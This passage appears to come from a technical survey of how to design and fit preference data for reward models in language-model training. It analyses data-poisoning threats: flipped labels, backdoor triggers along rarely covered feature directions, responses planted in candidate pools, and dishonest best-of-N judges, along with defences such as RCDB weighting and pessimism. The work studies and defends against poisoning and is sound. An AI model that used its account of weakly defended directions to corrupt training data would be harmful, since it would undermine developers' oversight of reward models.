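The same idea applies when a developer plans a whole data set. Let πᵢ be the share of labels given to candidate pair i, and let M = Σ πᵢxᵢxᵢᵀ. The Kiefer–Wolfowitz theorem states that the shares that maximise the determinant of M also minimise the largest value of xᵀM⁻¹x over all candidates, and that this smallest maximum equals d, the number of features. This holds because moving a little weight to pair x changes the logarithm of the determinant at the rate xᵀM⁻¹x − d. When the determinant is at its maximum, no such move can increase it, so no candidate has a value above d. For any choice of shares, the average of xᵀM⁻¹x weighted by those shares is exactly d, so the largest value cannot be below d.

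With m labels, the leverage of every comparison is then at most d/m. If the outcomes are also close to 50/50, flipping one label changes the score gap of any candidate pair by at most about 4d/m. For 160,000 comparisons and 4,096 features, this limit is 0.10. The limit grows when outcomes are lopsided and does not apply to pairs outside the candidate pool.

Maximising the smallest eigenvalue instead can remove useful checks. The three-prompt data put a third of the labels on each pair, which already gives the largest determinant those pairs allow. The smallest eigenvalue of M is largest when the first and third prompts get half the labels each and the second gets none. That raises it from 1/3 to 1/2 but leaves only two records to determine two weights, so if a biased annotator falsifies one record, the other cannot reveal the error. The design that maximises the smallest eigenvalue also depends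 on the units of the features, while the determinant ranks designs the same way in any units.

Neither criterion accounts for how predictable the outcome is. Two responses that differ more along a feature cover it better, but their label becomes easier to guess. If they differ along a single feature, the label carries the most information when the better response wins about 92% of the time. The best design therefore depends on the win probabilities, which developers don't know until they have estimated them from labels.

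### Designs for preference data

*Optimal Design for Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2024) applies this approach to linear rewards. It selects a data set before anyone labels it and bounds how much worse the fitted reward's top-ranked response can be than the best one. *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation* (2024) extends optimal design from pairs to ranked lists and leaves reward models for language models to future work.

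Han, Goyal and Ma (*Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, 2026) judge a choice of comparison pairs by the language model it produces. Generating responses is cheap, so they generate many for each prompt and pay people to label only selected pairs. They then train with direct preference optimisation and measure the trained model's expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from the original model. Their upper and lower bounds on the shortfall in this objective match, and both depend on the choice of pairs through a single information matrix. On synthetic problems, film reviews and HH-RLHF, their designs consistently used labels more efficiently than common selection rules.

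A larger pool helps because rare attributes are more likely to appear in it. Suppose 2% of responses use a certain format. Two random responses to a prompt differ in whether they use it 3.9% of the time, but a pool of 16 contains both kinds 27.6% of the time. A developer who labels one pair per prompt can therefore collect about seven times as many comparisons that cover the format.

Han, Goyal and Ma treat label noise as a separate question and use labels that follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, so their results do not show how well a selected data set resists poisoning. Better coverage should help, but two features of the method might favour an attacker. The design concentrates labels on directions that matter for the model's average performance, and a backdoor lies along a direction that almost never matters. Their theory also covers only directions along which at least one candidate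 pair differs, so if no prompt contains the trigger, no choice of pairs can protect against it.

The risk is greater if outsiders contribute responses to the pool. A design that seeks out unusual pairs would tend to select a strange response planted by an attacker. A direct test would be to flip the same number of labels in a random data set and a designed one of equal size, then compare the damage.

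### Best-of-N data

Many developers already select pairs in a simpler way. They sample N responses to a prompt (N here is not the number of items), let a judge pick the best, and pair it with a weaker one. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, work out what a Bradley–Terry fit learns from such pairs. Their simplest case draws the rejected response separately from the same language model. Let F be the share of that model's responses that are no better than a given one. When there are many possible responses, the fitted reward is then

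(N − 1)·log F + a constant.

The fitted reward keeps the true order, and the margins grow linearly with N. The gap between a response at the 90th percentile and a median one is 0.59 when N is 2 and 4.1 when N is 8. Larger margins make the order easier to learn, but more of the comparisons fall near the top of the quality range. The table shows the effect on a data set of 160,000 pairs.

| N | Pairs with both responses below the median | Pairs with both in the top tenth | Fitted chance that the top response beats a median one |
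|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20,000 | 3,000 | 67% |
| 8 | about 310 | 9,100 | 99.2% |
| 16 | about 1 | 13,000 | 99.997% |

A large N better covers the differences between good answers, which matter most late in training. But it leaves at most a few hundred direct comparisons for ranking poor answers, such as a clumsy refusal and a harmful reply.

Pukdee and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between margin and connectivity degree. As N grows, the comparison graph for each prompt approaches a star with the best response as its hub. If the rejected response is instead the worst of N, the graph shrinks to a single edge between the best and the worst. They argue that connectivity falls exponentially with N, but their upper bound for the star case includes a term that does not shrink with N.

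In the star case, the connectivity degree is at least 1/2 for any N if the chosen and rejected responses are independent. Let h be the difference between two reward functions. Under independence, the average squared gap of h is the variance of h over chosen responses, plus its variance over rejected responses, plus the squared difference of the two means. This sum is at least the variance over rejected responses, which come from the original language model. For two test responses from that model, the average squared gap is twice that variance, which gives the bound of 1/2. Comparing against a fixed reference response gives the same bound.

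The factor p(1 − p), which the connectivity degree leaves out, does collapse as N grows. For a comparison between the top response and a median one, it falls from 0.22 when N is 2 to 0.0077 when N is 8. This is a likelier reason for the accuracy loss that Pukdee and colleagues found on synthetic data, where test pairs came from the same distribution as the candidates. With few comparisons, a larger N was more accurate. From 8,192 comparisons on, N = 2 did at least as well as any larger N, and with 131,072 it beat N = 8 by up to 10 percentage points.

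On UltraFeedback prompts, they found no such reversal. A reward model trained on 2,048 pairs with N = 16 was as accurate as one trained on 8,192 pairs with N = 2. The first model needed a quarter as many labelled pairs but twice as many generated responses. This reduces the labelling work only if a judge can pick the best of 16 responses in a single judgement. Pukdee and colleagues say a knockout tournament takes log₂N comparisons, but this is the number of rounds. A tournament among 16 responses takes 15 comparisons, so 2,048 pairs would need about 30,700 judgements.

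The experiments used a reward model as an error-free judge, so they do not test corrupted choices either. A larger N gives a dishonest judge more responses to choose from. Suppose responses vary normally along some direction and the judge always picks the one furthest along it. If the rejected response is drawn at random from the rest, the pair differs along that direction by an average of 1.1 standard deviations when N is 2 and 1.9 when N is 16. A false choice then works more like an inserted comparison than a flipped label.

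Changing the mixture of candidates is more selective. The margin between two responses grows faster with N when more candidates fall between them in quality. On the PKU-SafeRLHF safety data set with N = 4, Pukdee and colleagues found that raising the share of low-scoring candidates improved test accuracy, while raising the share of high-scoring ones substantially reduced it. They attribute this to mediocre answers, which lie between harmful and acceptable ones.

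### Comparisons across prompts

Adding comparisons across prompts to connect the separate pieces of the comparison graph would do little to protect item scores. Connecting all the pairs in HH-RLHF takes at least 159,999 new comparisons. With exactly that many, the graph becomes a tree, in which every comparison has leverage 1, so one false label still determines the score gap between the two items it compares.

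With features, the benefit of comparing across prompts depends on coverage. Let W be the average covariance of the features within a prompt and V the covariance of the prompts' average features. The average xxᵀ is 2W for random pairs within a prompt and 2(W + V) for random pairs across prompts. The extra 2V covers directions in which prompts differ. Some of this extra information is used to estimate prompt-only offsets, but if the linear model is correct, the remaining coverage of gaps within a prompt is at least as good as it is with within-prompt pairs.

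In experiments by Sun and colleagues, reward models trained on comparisons across prompts picked better answers than those trained on comparisons within a prompt. The experiments simulated annotators with a trusted reward model that made more mistakes when the gap was small, and used 40,000 training labels for each of six language models. Each learned reward model then picked the answer it scored highest from 500 answers to each new prompt. Comparing across prompts helped most when the two answers to each prompt were of similar quality, where comparisons within a prompt often produced a useless reward model. It brought little benefit and no clear harm when each prompt's pair consisted of the best and worst of ten answers. Results for random pairs resembled those for pairs of similar quality.

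Sun and colleagues attribute the gain to label quality. In their example with normally distributed scores, annotators label 67.5% of same-prompt pairs correctly. If average quality varies between prompts as much as quality varies within a prompt, their formula gives 72.5% for pairs from different prompts. Their results do not separate this effect from that of better coverage.

A simulated annotator also avoids the difficulty of judging unlike answers, because it only compares two numbers. But if the trusted reward model learned only from same-prompt pairs, those numbers contain an arbitrary offset for each prompt. Human annotators might judge the prompts instead of the answers. For example, they might prefer a good recipe to a correct refusal of a dangerous request. Fitting the model to that preference would lower the weight on refusing, unless the model's features also describe how dangerous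 the prompt is.

### Giving uncertain comparisons less weight

If the data already exist, a developer can change the fit instead. Di, He and Gu (2024), in *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback*, study a learner that repeatedly sees a prompt, picks two answers and observes which one wins. The attacker sees the pair and the true outcome and may flip the label, up to C times in T rounds. Their algorithm, robust contextual dueling bandits (RCDB), fits a linear reward but gives each comparison the weight

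w = min( 1, α / √(xᵀΣ⁻¹x) ), with Σ = λI + κ·Σᵢ wᵢxᵢxᵢᵀ,

where the sum runs over the earlier comparisons, λ sets the penalty on large weights and κ is the smallest value of p(1 − p) that the model allows. The square root measures how uncertain the pair's gap is, so a comparison in a weakly covered direction gets less weight. The label plays no part in the rule.

Under this rule, flipping a comparison changes the gradient by wx, and the weight w limits the Σ⁻¹-norm of wx to at most α. C flips therefore add at most αC to the error of the fit. Di and colleagues choose α = √d/(C√κ), which makes this bound about as large as the error from ordinary label noise.

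They measure performance by regret, the total amount by which the rewards of the chosen answers fall short of the best available. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the regret is at most of order

(d√T + dC)/κ,

and they prove that for every algorithm there is some problem on which the regret is at least of this order, if T is at least dC and 4d²/25. Up to about √T flips thus cost no more than learning from honest labels does. For 160,000 comparisons that is 400 flips, or 0.25%, ignoring constants.

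Their lower bound is proved on a problem whose win-probability curve has slope κ everywhere, unlike the logistic function. For the logistic case, they give a second algorithm that estimates p(1 − p) for each comparison. This removes κ from the part of the regret that grows with √T, but the attack term is still of order dBC/κ, where B is the largest allowed length of the weight vector. The factor 1/κ is about 10 when B is 1 and about 400 when B is 3. An attacker can wait for near-certain comparisons, where a flip does the most harm.

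The developer must also guess C in advance. If the true number of flips exceeds the guess, the guarantee no longer holds and regret can grow in proportion to T. Di and colleagues cite a proof, for a closely related problem, that an algorithm learning at nearly the best rate from clean data cannot keep regret growing more slowly than T when the number of flips is of order √T or more.

*Robust Linear Dueling Bandits with Post-serving Context under Unknown Delays* (Oh, 2026) extends the rule to labels that arrive late. The matrix that sets the weights includes comparisons whose labels are still missing, so an attacker cannot change the weights by delaying labels. The regret is of order d(√T + C + D), where D measures the delays, which nearly matches a lower bound. In simulations with ten possible answers per round and 25 corrupted labels, the algorithm had lower regret than RCDB and three other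 methods.

### The cost of muting rare evidence

Suppose people have compared ten pairs that differ by one point on a feature that no other comparison covers. For 4,096 features, B = 1 and a budget of about 2,000 flips, RCDB's formula gives α = 0.1 and assigns each of the ten comparisons a weight of about 0.1. Suppose also that the honest labels split 5–5 and an attacker flips three of them in favor of the responses that score higher on the feature. With a penalty equivalent to a Gaussian prior with variance 1 in both fits, the fitted weight on the feature rises from 0 to 0.90 in an ordinary fit but only to 0.24 under RCDB.

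If the honest record is 8–2, the fitted weight is also 0.24 instead of 0.90, because the rule treats both cases the same. It reduces the weight of all ten comparisons equally, so the honest labels gain no influence relative to the false ones. The protection comes from the penalty, which pulls the estimate towards zero when the comparisons have little total weight. Comparisons along this feature would get full weight only once there were about 1,700 of them.

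RCDB can recover from this because it chooses its own comparisons. It adds a bonus to pairs with uncertain gaps, so it keeps collecting labels where it has discounted them. A developer with a fixed data set can't do this, so the discounted direction stays discounted. Oh warns practitioners to calibrate these methods to avoid filtering out legitimate minority feedback as adversarial noise.

### Pessimistic scores

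With a fixed data set, a developer can subtract an allowance for uncertainty from each response's estimated reward instead of adding a bonus. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao developed this approach, called pessimism, for preference data. In a simple version, the developer estimates how much each response improves on a familiar reference answer, subtracts two standard errors and trains the language model on the result. The data then only need to cover the directions in which a good response differs from the reference for the developer to find it. Poor coverage elsewhere does no harm, because the subtraction keeps uncertain responses from scoring well by chance.

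Suppose one kind of response has an 8–2 record against the reference, and another has an estimated lead of 0.5 from 1,000 comparisons. The first has an estimated lead of 1.39 with a standard error of 0.79, so its pessimistic score is −0.19. The second ranks higher, with a pessimistic score of 0.37. Flipping three comparisons to turn a 5–5 record into 8–2 would therefore not move the first kind above the second.

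If the attacker inserts 20 more wins, the record becomes 28–2 and the pessimistic score rises to 1.18, because enough consistent false comparisons raise the estimated score and reduce its uncertainty. The allowance can include a term for corruption, as the error bound of Di and colleagues does, but the developer must again guess how many labels are false. Pessimism also lowers the scores of rare good behaviour. An honest 8–2 record for an unusual but correct refusal gets the same −0.19.

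### When honest comparisons do harm

Extra honest comparisons can also damage an estimate. In *Entrywise Error Bounds for Spectral Ranking with Semi-Random Adversaries*, Lee, Makur and Singh (2026) start from a random graph in which each pair of items has at least some probability p of being compared. An adversary may raise the probability for any pairs, but every label stays honest. Such increases can also occur without an attacker, for instance when chess players from the same country meet more often.

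The spectral method ranks items by a random walk that moves from each item towards the opponents that beat it. The probability of each step is divided by the largest number of opponents any item has. Suppose equally good items form two large halves, and every pair has a 10% chance of being compared. The spectral gap of the walk is then about 0.50. Adding comparisons until every pair within each half is compared makes the walk cross between the halves far less often, and the gap falls to about 0.09.

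Lee and colleagues prove that the method keeps its usual accuracy if this gap stays above a constant. Otherwise, they reweight the edges to undo the adversary's additions. They show that for sufficiently dense graphs, reweighting restores the error bounds that hold for uniformly sampled graphs.

The maximum-likelihood fit of a correct model does not have this weakness. An added comparison never reduces the spectral gap of the ordinary Laplacian or any eigenvalue of the design covariance. If people judge the first pair in the three-prompt example ten times instead of once, the smallest eigenvalue of the design covariance rises from 1 to 1.9. But the connectivity degree for test pairs that differ only in detail or only in politeness falls from 0.67 to 0.32, because it uses averages and the repeated pair now makes up a larger share of the data. The repeated pair can also shift the fitted weights,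 as it did in the earlier example where the features left out correctness.

Lee and colleagues' reweighting reduces the influence of crowded comparisons, which suits honest data with uneven coverage. RCDB reduces the influence of rare comparisons, which suits data in which some labels are false. The comparisons in a weak direction may be both few and partly false, in which case the two methods conflict. Optimal design also conflicts with RCDB. A developer who used both would pay for labels on the pairs with the most uncertain gaps and then discount those labels for the same uncertainty.

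The conflict eases if the developer knows where some of the labels came from. Labels from trusted annotators can keep full weight while the limit applies only to the rest. Trusted labels help most on pairs with high leverage, where few other comparisons could reveal a false label. In the example with ten comparisons, ten more from trusted annotators with an honest 5–5 split would reduce the effect of the three flips on the fitted weight from 0.24 to about 0.08.
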